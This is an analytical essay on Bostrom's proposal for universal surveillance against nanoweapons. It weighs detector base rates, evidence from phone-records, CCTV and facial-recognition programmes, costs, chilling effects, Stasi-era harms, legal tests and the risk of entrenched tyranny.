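Any detector used to monitor everyone will sometimes flag an innocent person and sometimes miss an attacker. When attackers are extremely rare, even a very accurate detector flags far more innocent people than attackers, because nearly everyone it screens is innocent. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has built such a detector. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting an attack, which matches Bostrom's rate of one in a million. Suppose also that, over a year, the system detects 99 percent of the plotters and falsely flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

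| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 7,920 | 80 |
| Innocent people | about 8 million | about 7.99 billion |

For each plotter it catches, the system flags about 1,010 innocent people. The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

odds of guilt after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by 990, which raises them from one in a million to only about one in a thousand.

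Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also imagines states jailing anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 percent chance of attempting such an attack, which is almost the same standard. Both are predictions about frightened societies, and he recommends neither. In the example, jailing a hundred innocent people per captured plotter would mean jailing 792,000 innocent people, so the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01 percent, a tenth of the assumed rate. If there were only 800 plotters, it would have to be 0.001 percent.

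The example may also overstate the number of plotters. Bostrom's 8,000 are people whom no punishment would deter, and most of them might not be preparing an attack in a given year. If one in a hundred were, the system would flag about 100,000 innocent people for each plotter it caught.

Reducing false alarms does not help the system catch the 80 plotters it misses. If the weapon copies itself and spreads, even one missed plotter might be fatal. To have a 50 percent chance of catching all 8,000, the system would need to detect 99.991 percent of them, if detections are independent. For a 99 percent chance, it would need to detect about 99.9999 percent.

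A yearly false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because software that judged each person once a day could wrongly flag someone only once in 365,000 judgements. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand every day, it would raise 2.9 billion false alarms a year.

### Adding stages of review

In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, an officer responds to an alarm by looking at the feed and can then send an inspector, so an alarm does not have to lead to an arrest. The table continues the example with invented but fairly optimistic figures for those two steps.

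| Stage | Plotters passed on | Innocent people passed on | Plotters remaining | Innocent people remaining | Plotters missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 99% | 0.1% | 7,920 | 8,000,000 | 80 |
| Officer reviews the feed | 95% | 1% | 7,524 | 80,000 | 476 |
| Inspector visits | 99% | 1% | 7,449 | 800 | 551 |

After the officer's review, about eleven innocent people remain flagged for each plotter, well within the ratio that Bostrom thinks the public would accept. After the inspector's visit, plotters outnumber the innocent by nine to one. The review is also affordable, since about 4,400 full-time officers could handle all 8 million alarms if each took an hour. But it raises the number of missed plotters from 80 to 551, because each stage is another chance to clear a real plotter by mistake. Review also takes time, which matters if a nanofactory can make the weapon overnight.

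To miss fewer plotters, the operators could run two different detectors and investigate anyone either flagged. If each detector caught 99 percent of plotters and their mistakes were unrelated, the expected number of missed plotters would fall from 80 to 0.8, while false alarms would double to 16 million. Officers could then sort through the alarms. But the mistakes would probably be related. Someone who hid an illegal nanofactory inside the case of a legal one might fool the cameras, the officer and the inspector for the same reason.

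In Bostrom's citizens' vote, 100 random people watch a clip, and ten votes send it to the authorities. The outcome is surprisingly sensitive to how likely each juror is to find the clip suspicious. If each juror has a 5 percent chance of finding an innocent clip suspicious, it goes forward about 3 percent of the time. If the chance is 10 percent, it goes forward 55 percent of the time. A plotter's clip that a fifth of jurors would recognise as dangerous almost always goes forward, but one that only a twentieth would recognise is dropped 97 percent of the time. The vote might therefore clear most plotters if jurors could not tell what a nanofactory was making.

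### Too few attacks to learn from

Banks use software to detect stolen credit cards, and it works reasonably well because fraud is common and customers report it, so the bank soon learns which alarms were right and which thefts it missed. Terrorism provides much less to learn from. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concludes that data mining, or searching large collections of records for patterns, has helped companies to spot consumer fraud but is less useful against terrorism, because so little is known about which patterns indicate an attack. According to the report, even well-managed programmes were likely to produce significant rates of false positives, especially if they were highly automated. The Council also found no scientific consensus that techniques for detecting suspicious behaviour by software were ready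 for operational use. The Noisy Channel's *NRC report data mining wont find the terrorists* (2008), a blog post, quotes the report as calling the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development.

That verdict is 18 years old, and software has since become far better at interpreting video and text. But there are still no examples for it to learn from, such as footage of someone making a nanoweapon, because nobody has ever made one.

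Testing would be as difficult as training. Under a common statistical rule, testers who see no errors in n trials can be 95 percent confident that a detector's true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the false-alarm rate is under 0.01 percent, they would need to run the system on 30,000 innocent people without an error, which they could do in a small town. Meeting the same standard for missed attackers would require testing 30,000 attackers without a miss. Testers could hire actors to pose as attackers, but the actors would use only the methods that the testers had thought of.

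So an operator could know quite precisely how often the system troubled innocent people, but would have to guess how often it missed attackers.

### Phone records and intercepted messages

The American phone-records programme is the best-documented attempt to find terrorists by collecting data about nearly everyone. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency in the US executive branch, investigated the programme after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked its existence in 2013. The Board's chairman presented its findings to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014).

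Under the programme, certain telephone companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) nearly all their call records. These showed the two numbers, the date, the time and the duration of each call, but not the conversation. The agency kept them for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with the suspect's, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. If each phone had been in touch with 100 others, a search could reach a million numbers from one suspect.

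The Board, which had access to classified material, found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years, it had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The programme mainly supplied extra leads on people investigators already knew about and showed that some foreign plots had no American connection. Two of the Board's five members disagreed with parts of the analysis. Congress later replaced the programme with a narrower one, which still collected 434 million call records in 2018, concerning more than 19 million phone numbers, according to the Board.

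In Britain, Anderson (2016) reached a much more favourable verdict in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, which examined four powers to gather data in bulk that Parliament was then debating. He and a small team with security clearance studied about 60 cases, questioned some 85 intelligence officials, and asked for internal documents that might weaken the agencies' argument. They found a "proven operational case" for bulk interception of communications, bulk collection of communications data, and keeping large sets of personal data. They judged the case for the fourth power, hacking devices in bulk, distinct but unproven, since the agencies had not yet used it. Just under half of the intelligence reports from GCHQ, the British signals agency, drew on bulk interception. Alternatives existed in some of the cases but were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive. A single analyst could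 search the combined phone data in hours, which proved vital after the attempted car bombings in London and the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007.

The two reviews reached different conclusions partly because they used different tests. The American Board asked whether the programme had changed the outcome of a case. Anderson asked whether each power had made a significant contribution. He considered it "unduly simplistic" to demand that a single power avert an attack or lead to an arrest, because investigators usually combine many sources. He did not do a cost-benefit analysis, and the government had not asked him to judge whether the powers were proportionate.

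Neither review estimated a detection rate. GCHQ told Anderson that, of the cyberattacks on Britain that the agencies detected in the first half of 2016, 95 percent were discovered only through bulk interception. That figure leaves out the attacks they missed, and nobody knows how many there were. Both programmes also mostly started from people or fragments of information that had already aroused suspicion, so they are weak evidence about a system that has to pick out a stranger with no suspicious contacts, as a solitary nanoweapon builder might be.

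### Cameras on the street

Research on street cameras is more rigorous, because crimes are common enough to count. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, pooled 40 years of evaluations and found a "significant and modest" fall in crime. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a guide for British police that draws mainly on a review of 76 studies, puts the overall fall at 13 percent in places with cameras, compared with places without them. That is far smaller than the near-total fall that Brin reported in King's Lynn.

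| Setting or type of crime | Change in crime |
|---|---|
| Car parks | down 37% |
| Residential areas | down 12% |
| City and town centres | no significant change |
| Drug crime | down 20% |
| Vehicle and property crime | down 14% |
| Violent crime | no significant change |
| Schemes with live monitoring | down 15% |
| Schemes without live monitoring | no significant change |

In these studies, cameras reduced crime when somebody was watching and could respond, but had no significant effect when they only recorded. This supports Bostrom's design over Sawyer's Alibi Archive. The result for violent crime is more discouraging, because violence is closer to what a system guarding against nanoweapons would have to prevent. Cameras may work mainly by making thieves afraid of getting caught, though the studies did not test this. If that is how they work, they would do little against people whom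 punishment does not deter.

### Facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police say they park a van with cameras at an agreed spot, and software compares each passer-by's face with a watchlist approved in advance. If the software finds a match, it alerts officers nearby.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the system wrongly flagged ten people in that period, eight of them black, and that none of the ten were arrested. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) said the system had scanned over 3 million faces and objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. A later Metropolitan Police release, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives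 12 false alerts among more than 3 million faces in a year.

Ten false alerts in 3 million scans is a very low rate, one in 300,000. But if each of the world's 8 billion people walked past one such camera every day, that rate would produce almost 10 million false alerts a year. This is equal to about 0.12 percent of the population, slightly worse than the rate in the worked example. A longer list of suspects would produce more false alerts, because the software would compare each face with more photographs.

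The London system still makes far more arrests than false alerts, for two reasons. Wanted people are fairly common, and the police made about one arrest for every 3,100 faces scanned, more than 300 times Bostrom's rate of one in a million. The software's task is also easier than identifying dangerous people from their behaviour, because someone has already decided whom to look for and supplied a photograph.

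Two later trials show how much the results depend on the setting. In Croydon, in south London, police mounted cameras on lamp posts and other street fixtures for six months. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. They got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). None of these figures counts the wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert.

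### From ordinary crime to a single catastrophe

Evidence from ordinary policing can help estimate the burden of a surveillance system. It can show how often software flags innocent people, whether live monitoring works better than recording, and what the equipment costs. These results should apply fairly well to a system that looks for nanotechnology weapons, because the innocent people under surveillance would be much the same.

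Estimates of how much surveillance reduces ordinary crime are a poor guide to how well it would protect against nanotechnology weapons. A 13 percent fall in crime is worthwhile for a car park, where each prevented theft is a gain regardless of how many others succeed. If one attack can devastate civilisation, preventing 13 percent of attacks is nearly worthless, and so is preventing 90 percent if there are dozens of attackers. Unlike ordinary criminals, the attackers might also plan for years, study the system and not care what happened to them afterwards.

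The same caution applies to the failures. The phone-records programme recorded who had called whom, while a freedom tag would capture video and audio of nearly everything its wearer did. The programme's poor record is a reason to distrust officials' claims about a new system until they produce evidence, but it does not prove that a much more intrusive system would fail.

Years of peace would not show that a system was working. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent a year, and surveillance halves it. The chance of a decade with no attack is then about 90 percent without the system and 95 percent with it. After a quiet decade, supporters could credit the system and opponents could say there had been nothing to stop. The lack of attacks could not settle the argument, because it would be almost as likely either way.

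### Checking the $140 figure

Bostrom wrote in 2019 that if the cost of his Panopticon fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be under continuous surveillance for less than 1 percent of world GDP. He gives no breakdown of this hypothetical price. The claim holds only if world output exceeds $14,000 per person. The table uses rounded figures. Purchasing power parity adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries.

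| | World GDP | GDP per person | $140 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, market prices | $88 trillion | $11,300 | 1.2% |
| 2019, purchasing power parity | $135 trillion | $17,300 | 0.8% |
| 2026, market prices | $120 trillion | $14,500 | 1.0% |
| 2026, purchasing power parity | $215 trillion | $25,900 | 0.5% |

The claim was therefore correct in 2019 only at purchasing power parity, and at market prices it is now borderline. But with inflation, what cost $140 in 2019 would cost about $180 today, which is again 1.2 percent of world GDP at market prices. Market prices are a better guide for cameras and computer chips, which cost much the same everywhere, and purchasing power parity is better for staff, whose wages vary from country to country. On any of these measures, the cost is roughly 1 percent of world GDP.

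The larger uncertainty is whether anyone could run the system for $140 per person per year. That is 1.6 cents an hour for the camera, connection, storage and analysis, which would be too little to pay human watchers. At $2 an hour, watching one person around the clock would cost $17,520 a year, and watching everyone would cost more than the world's annual economic output at market prices.

The idea is conceivable only because software could monitor the video. AI models can now describe what people are doing in a video, and the price of using them has fallen steeply since Bostrom wrote. Police are interested for the same reason. SC Media reports that the head of the Metropolitan Police wants more AI analysis of camera footage even though his budget is tight. But a model accurate enough to keep false alarms near 0.01 percent would cost more to run than a crude one. Operators could save money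 by using a cheap program to screen all the video and send the most suspicious 1 percent to a better model. If the better model cost $1 per hour of video, this would add one cent to the average cost per hour, which would use up most of the budget. The better model would also never analyze footage that the cheap program had failed to flag.

The London railway trial, which gives a rough check from real equipment, spent £320,000 to scan about half a million faces, or 64 pence each. Scanning everyone once a day at that price would cost about £230 per person per year, more than Bostrom's figure for watching them continuously. A permanent system should be much cheaper per scan, because the trial's setup cost was spread over only a few weeks of use.

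### Reviewers, response teams and security

Bostrom attributes the falling price to cameras, data transmission, storage, computing and AI. He mentions monitoring stations and response units elsewhere but does not estimate their cost. Assuming an average salary of $20,000 a year, including overheads, allows rough estimates.

About 280,000 officers could review the alarms for less than $1 per person per year, even if the software flagged one person in a thousand every day and each alarm took ten minutes.

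Response teams would cost more, because they have to be close enough to arrive in time. Keeping one two-person team on duty day and night for every 10,000 people would take about ten officers. Worldwide, that would be 8.3 million officers, at a cost of about $20 per year for each person in the world. Teams able to deal safely with an unknown nanoweapon would need far more training and equipment than this estimate covers.

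Security is the hardest cost to estimate. The network would carry a live view of every home, bank, laboratory and military office, so intelligence services and criminal groups would want to break into it. Operators would have to protect billions of tags, the data centres and the links between them, and vet the staff. A weapon-maker who could feed false video into the system would defeat it. Poor countries would also have to bring reliable electricity and network coverage to places that have neither before tags could work there.

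Bostrom suggests that at $140 the system would plausibly save money, because it would nearly eliminate many forms of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. The research on cameras gives this little support. If the system reduced the total cost of crime by only 13 percent, crime would have to cost almost 8 percent of world GDP for the savings to cover a system costing 1 percent of GDP. A tag that records everything should deter more crime than a street camera, but nobody has measured how much more.

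Cost alone is unlikely to settle whether the system is worth building. At $140 per person, it would cost about $1.2 trillion a year. If it reduced the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1.2 billion people by one percentage point, it would save an average of 12 million lives a year. That is $100,000 per life, which is cheap by the standards of rich countries. If it reduced the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, each life saved would cost $10 million, about as much as American regulators are usually willing to spend. A government would have to guess which reduction was closer to the truth, because it could not measure the detection rate on real attackers. These estimates also leave out the effects of surveillance on people who would never have attacked anyone.

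## Weighing the cost to civil liberties

Almost everyone under universal surveillance would be innocent, and they would bear most of the harm. Bostrom warns that an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and that people with unpopular beliefs or unusual ways of living would lose the protection of anonymity. He adds that people who thought everything they said was on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". Despots could also use such a system to protect themselves from rebellion, a danger that depends on who comes to rule.

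His list leaves out wrongful suspicion and unequal enforcement, which harm some people much more than others. It also leaves out the harm of being watched at home, apart from any effect on behaviour. The table separates six harms, with an invented example of each. Self-censorship here means holding back for fear of punishment, and conformity means copying the majority to avoid disapproval.

| Harm | Example in a search for nanoweapons | Would it remain if every officer obeyed the rules? |
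|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Software analyses a couple's argument in their kitchen | Yes |
| Self-censorship | A student avoids reading about molecular machines | Yes, if she fears an alarm |
| Pressure to conform | A man gives up a harmless hobby that looks odd on camera | Yes |
| Wrongful suspicion | A response team breaks into an amateur chemist's home | Yes, because detectors make mistakes |
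| Unequal enforcement | Inspectors visit one ethnic group more than others | Partly, since software can be biased too |
| Loss of anonymity | A dissident cannot attend a meeting without leaving a record | Partly, since officials can restore redacted names |

Some privacy might disappear even without official surveillance. *Privacy Implications of Nanotechnology*, an essay by Gutierrez for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, traces the privacy risk to safe devices that people use unethically. If anyone could buy a nearly invisible camera, neighbours and companies would already be watching, and official surveillance would remove only whatever privacy was left, though the state, unlike a neighbour, can arrest the people it watches.

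### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, millions of people learned at about the same time that the NSA was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Researchers could then compare what people read and searched for before and after the news.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted the monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose them from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. His model was, in simplified form:

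views = a + b × (month) + c × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + d × (months since the disclosures)

Here c is the sudden change in June 2013 and d is the change in the monthly trend. The sudden change was a loss of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May. The article on Hamas distorted the data because its readership rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of 2012 and 2014. Without that article, the drop was just under 25 percent, and the monthly trend went from a rise of about 41,000 views to a fall of about 26,000.

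English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 percent of its traffic that June, which leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points to explain. Penney therefore compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles on less worrying subjects. Traffic to the sensitive articles fell by 26 percent, while traffic to articles on infrastructure fell by only 2 percent. Traffic to articles on domestic security fell by 19 percent in one version of the analysis and 7 percent in another, and neither fall was statistically significant. The infrastructure comparison is good evidence of a chilling effect, but the gap between 26 and 19 percent is not. The Boston Marathon bombing that April had probably also increased interest in terrorism, so part of the fall could be due to that interest fading.

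In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners during 2013. They asked nearly 6,000 online workers to rate how likely the terms were to get someone into trouble. Searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the American government fell by roughly 10 percent, although Penney gives the study's figure as 5 percent. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms also fell. Few people had switched to a more private search engine instead. At the end of 2013, DuckDuckGo had 0.4 percent of Google's traffic.

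The two studies found an effect in the same direction, but it is less clear how long it lasted. Penney's data suggest a decline that continued for at least a year. He also describes Sören Preibusch's study of Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor, which found that people changed their behaviour at first but the change "faded quickly".

Both studies measured the effect of news about surveillance, since the surveillance itself had been going on for years. They cannot show how wearing a camera would affect people. In a later chapter, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker discuss the common argument that mass digital monitoring affects people less than a police car beside the road, because it signals no interest in any one person. Bostrom's freedom tag would be harder to ignore, since an officer could speak through it.

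The subjects that readers avoided were lawful. Surveillance for nanoweapons would make chemistry and molecular design sensitive subjects, so it could scare off people who might otherwise have noticed a dangerous flaw in a nanofactory or invented a defence.

### Speaking and publishing under observation

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, reminded a randomly chosen group among about 250 participants that the government might be monitoring them online. Choosing the group at random made it easier to identify the cause of any change. She then showed the participants a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would be willing to comment. Among those who had seen the reminder, people who thought surveillance was justified were less willing to speak when they believed their opinion was unpopular. Social Science Space (2016) quotes her warning that such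 programmes may "threaten the disclosure of minority views". The experiment measured what people said they would do about one post, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of monitoring.

Writers reported similar caution. Marthews and Tucker cite a November 2013 survey by PEN, the American writers' organisation, in which 28 percent of the members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the disclosures. The most worried members may have been the most likely to respond.

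Early in 2025, a list of words that the US government had flagged became public. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, compared economists at universities that relied heavily on federal money with other economists in the United States and Britain. Those at the more dependent universities cut back on work about gender, race and the environment that used the flagged words. The effect was about the same when the researchers excluded papers that acknowledged federal funding, which points to self-censorship more than to cancelled grants. This is strong evidence that political pressure can change what scholars write, but because the pressure came through money, the study cannot separate the effect of being monitored from the fear of losing funds.

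Nearly perfect surveillance might affect speech differently from patchy surveillance. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a formal model in which people weigh their wish to dissent against the risk of punishment. When surveillance in the model is perfect, the boldest people dissent as much as they want to, and everyone else suppresses whatever the authorities would punish. This result is a deduction from the model's assumptions, and it applies to nanoweapon surveillance only if people expect the authorities to punish dissent as well as weapon-making.

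### Informers in East Germany

The best evidence on long-term harm comes from East Germany. In the 1980s, about 1 percent of its population secretly informed on friends, neighbours and colleagues for the Stasi, the secret police. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) examined whether people from more heavily monitored counties still differed from others after reunification in 1990.

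The Stasi may have recruited more informers where it expected trouble, so simply comparing counties would be misleading. The three economists instead used differences between Stasi districts. The central government made nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office decided how to secure its own territory, so two neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could be alike in most ways and yet have quite different numbers of informers. To exclude local reasons for recruiting, the economists predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district.

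The results are for an increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, which is a little more than a third of the average density:

| Outcome after reunification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | down 0.1 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | down 4.5 percentage points |
| Share of time spent unemployed | up 1.4 percentage points |
| Probability of self-employment | down 1.6 percentage points |
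| Monthly income | down €84, or about 5 percent |

The loss of income was about the same as from 0.6 fewer years of schooling. Interest in politics was already lower just after reunification, and the economic effects appeared by the mid-1990s. That order fits the economists' explanation that lost trust led to lower earnings. The effects were smaller for the next generation, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

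The economists' comparison of neighbouring counties is much stronger evidence of cause than a plain correlation, which pointed the other way for trust in strangers. The comparison would be wrong only if another difference between districts changed at the same borders. The counties looked similar on the measures the economists checked, including voting and unemployment in 1933, and the results held when they controlled for political arrests.

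It is less certain how far the findings apply to a camera system. The Stasi punished people for their opinions and made them wonder which of their friends was betraying them, and software that looked only for weapons would do neither. But Bostrom expected a government facing nuclear weapons that were easy to make to pay informants as well as install monitors, which would be much closer to the East German system. If universal surveillance lowered incomes worldwide by 5 percent, the loss would be about five times the running cost of $140 per person.

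### Whether less crime and more trust would compensate

Bostrom argues that better social control could bring benefits besides preventing catastrophe. It might reduce crime and the need for harsh punishment. People might also trust one another more, which would allow new kinds of social and economic activity. This reasoning is plausible, since a homeowner might happily rent a room to a stranger if the police were certain to catch any thief.

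Evidence from East Germany suggests that surveillance reduces trust, though that state used it to suppress dissent. The effect on trust would probably depend on what people thought the watchers were looking for. Strangers might seem safer if the system acted only on violence and theft, but more dangerous if it also recorded political meetings. No country has tried the more limited system on its whole population, so Bostrom's claim that surveillance could increase trust remains a conjecture.

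### Who would come under suspicion

A detector's false alarms might fall more heavily on some groups than others. In one year, London's facial recognition system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of whom were black. If 40 percent of passers-by had been black and everyone had been equally likely to be wrongly flagged, the chance of eight or more of the ten being black would have been about 1 percent. The software may be less accurate for black faces, or the watchlist may contain more black faces, which would create more opportunities for black passers-by to be falsely matched.

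People also choose surveillance targets unevenly. After September 11, the New York Police Department sent plain-clothes officers to record where Muslims lived, ate and prayed. In 2012 a senior commander testified that the unit responsible had not produced a lead that started an investigation during his six years in charge. O'Neal (2015) reviewed studies of American surveillance after the attacks and concluded that some groups had substantially changed how they worked and lived.

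Monitoring everyone could in principle be fairer than monitoring selected people, because nobody would be singled out for a camera. But officers would still have to decide which alarms to pursue. If they had learned to associate danger with one group, they would visit its members more often, and those visits would produce more records that seemed to justify suspicion.

### How much surveillance people accept

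According to Pew Research Center surveys that Marthews and Tucker cite, 50 percent of Americans approved of the NSA's programmes in July 2013 and 44 percent disapproved. By January 2014, 53 percent disapproved.

A visible attack changes opinion quickly. Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the average person will have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. In 1997, 29 percent said yes, compared with 55 percent in the days after September 11, 2001, and 40 percent in 2011. Given the timing, the attacks very likely caused the rise. In *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), Darren Davis and Brian Silver found that people who felt more threatened were more willing to give up liberties, but people who distrusted the government were reluctant no matter how threatened they felt. Black Americans were much less willing to give up liberties than white Americans.

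Answers to questions about "some civil liberties" don't reliably show whether people would accept cameras in their bedrooms. But they do suggest that support would be lowest before the first attack, when a system against nanoweapons would already have to be ready. Support would be easier to win after an attack, but frightened voters might agree to measures they would later regret and find hard to remove.

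### What the courts would ask

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves an accepted aim such as national security, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition includes proportionality, meaning the intrusion must not be excessive for what it achieves.

The leading judgment on mass surveillance is *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case brought after Snowden's disclosures. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats. But it found that Britain had violated the right to private life, partly because a government minister approved the warrants instead of an independent body. The Court considered the intrusion fairly minor when a computer collects messages, but increasingly serious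 at each stage up to an analyst reading them.

A government could cite that reasoning in favour of software that watches everyone and shows officers very little. But the British programme mainly concerned international communications, while a tag would film people inside their homes from the start. The government would also have to explain why narrower measures, such as monitoring nanofactories, were not enough. The Convention lets states suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but the emergency has to be actual or imminent, and a weapon that nobody can build does not create such an emergency.

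The Fourth Amendment grew out of hostility to general warrants, which let British officials search wherever they liked. It forbids unreasonable searches and requires warrants to describe the place to be searched. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court considered roadblocks at which police checked drivers for drugs without suspecting any of them. Officers had stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 people, about one for every eleven vehicles. The Court still ruled against the city, because the roadblocks' main purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime. It added that a roadblock tailored to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful.

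That exception is the best American precedent for nanoweapon surveillance, but it would cover a response to a specific warning far more easily than permanent monitoring of every home. The judgment also complicates Bostrom's economic argument. He expects the system to pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime, but the more the police used it for that purpose, the more it would resemble the Indianapolis roadblocks.

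### Whether a large enough threat outweighs privacy

Courts can decide whether surveillance is lawful, and legislators can change the law, but people would still disagree about whether surveillance is right. Bostrom presumes that even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. On this view, privacy is valuable, but so are the lives of the people who would die without surveillance, and a government that let them die would also have failed to protect their rights.

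Someone who cared only about total welfare could calculate a break-even point. If surveillance cut the yearly risk of devastation by one percentage point, it would save an average of 12 million lives a year. If each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, that is 480 million years of life, or about 22 days for each of the world's 8 billion people. Surveillance would then be worthwhile if living under it for a year was less bad for the average person than losing 22 days of life. If it cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the break-even point would be about five hours.

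Many people would accept a loss of a few hours or days, but that average doesn't show who would bear the loss. In *Security and Liberty* (2003), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to the image of balancing liberty against security because the people who lose their liberty are often a minority, while the majority gains the security. He also wanted evidence that giving up a liberty would make anyone safer.

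Others reject the calculation. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights constrain what anyone may do to a person, and that a larger total benefit does not cancel them. Someone who applied this to the home could say that filming innocent people in their bedrooms is wrong even if it saves lives, because it uses them as a means to other people's safety. Nozick left open whether such constraints still hold when breaking them would prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". The deaths of more than a billion people would surely qualify, and an absolute right to privacy is hard to defend at that scale.

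The more defensible view is that an uncertain threat cannot justify a certain harm on this scale. Billions of people would lose their privacy at once, while the benefit would depend on a weapon that may never exist and a detector that nobody could test on real attackers. Supporters can reply that insurance works the same way, since homeowners pay every year for protection against fires that most of them will never have. But insurers have long records of fires, and homeowners who think the premium is too high can usually decline the insurance.

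The civil liberties objection weakens as evidence of the threat accumulates. If someone built an unrestricted nanofactory and others began to copy it, the danger would no longer be speculative, and a temporary search of many homes might be justified. Even then, the intrusion would have to be necessary, and a government could not honestly claim that it needed to film people's bedrooms if it had not tried secure factories or controls on feedstock.

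## Judging whether surveillance would entrench tyranny

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler worried about states as well as terrorists and accidents. He warned that a government with molecular manufacturing could fill the environment with tiny sensors and use software to listen. It could also stop needing its people, because most citizens are useful to a state for making, moving or growing things, and replicating factories run by advanced AI could do that work instead. A ruler might then see little reason to keep the population alive. A government looking for nanoweapons would install the same kind of sensors, so anyone judging such a proposal has to ask what a bad ruler would do with them.

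### Why rulers have needed people

Watching a population used to require the help of a sizeable part of that population. The Stasi relied on about one East German in a hundred to inform on the others, and on paid staff to open letters, listen to tapes and make arrests. Any of these people could refuse, work slowly or warn a friend. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of police and soldiers waited nearby. The crowd was far bigger than local commanders had expected. They held their forces back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

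Automation leaves fewer people in a position to refuse. In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, software does nearly all the watching, and most of the remaining staff are response officers. With one officer for every thousand people, as in the cost estimate above, the system would need about a tenth as many people, relative to population, as the Stasi had informers, and drones could replace some of the officers. In their chapter on nanotechnology in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Phoenix and Treder warned that a state that knew its people's every movement "would have power unequalled by history's most repressive regimes". They added that powerful computers might make this possible even without nanotechnology.

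A government that has replaced its informers may still need workers and taxpayers, which gives citizens leverage. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments. About 53 percent of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Non-violent movements drew more people, and governments struggled when workers, officials and soldiers stopped cooperating. Nanofactories would weaken this kind of resistance even without surveillance, because a ruler who can make food, goods and weapons automatically can ignore a strike. Surveillance would also let the ruler find the organisers before a strike began.

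### Freitas's case for tolerating some terrorism

Freitas weighed protection from terrorists against the danger from rulers in an essay called *What Price Freedom?* He argued as follows:

1. A surveillance system that could stop terrorists could also stop people who resist a tyrant, since both have to meet, plan and obtain equipment in secret.
2. A tyrant would have better weapons than terrorists, so a tyrant's misuse of the technology would probably do more harm than theirs.
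3. Tolerating some terrorism may therefore be a smaller risk than building a system that would leave people unable to remove a tyrant.

How far surveillance would stop resistance depends on what the system watches. The argument is much stronger against Bostrom's tags than against controls on factories, which reveal far less about people's lives. But a tyrant could also use factory controls to stop people from printing leaflets or making radios.

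The claim about weapons is persuasive for guns, drones and bombs, because a state can afford more factories and engineers and doesn't have to hide them. It is less persuasive for replicators, with which a small group could do as much harm as a government.

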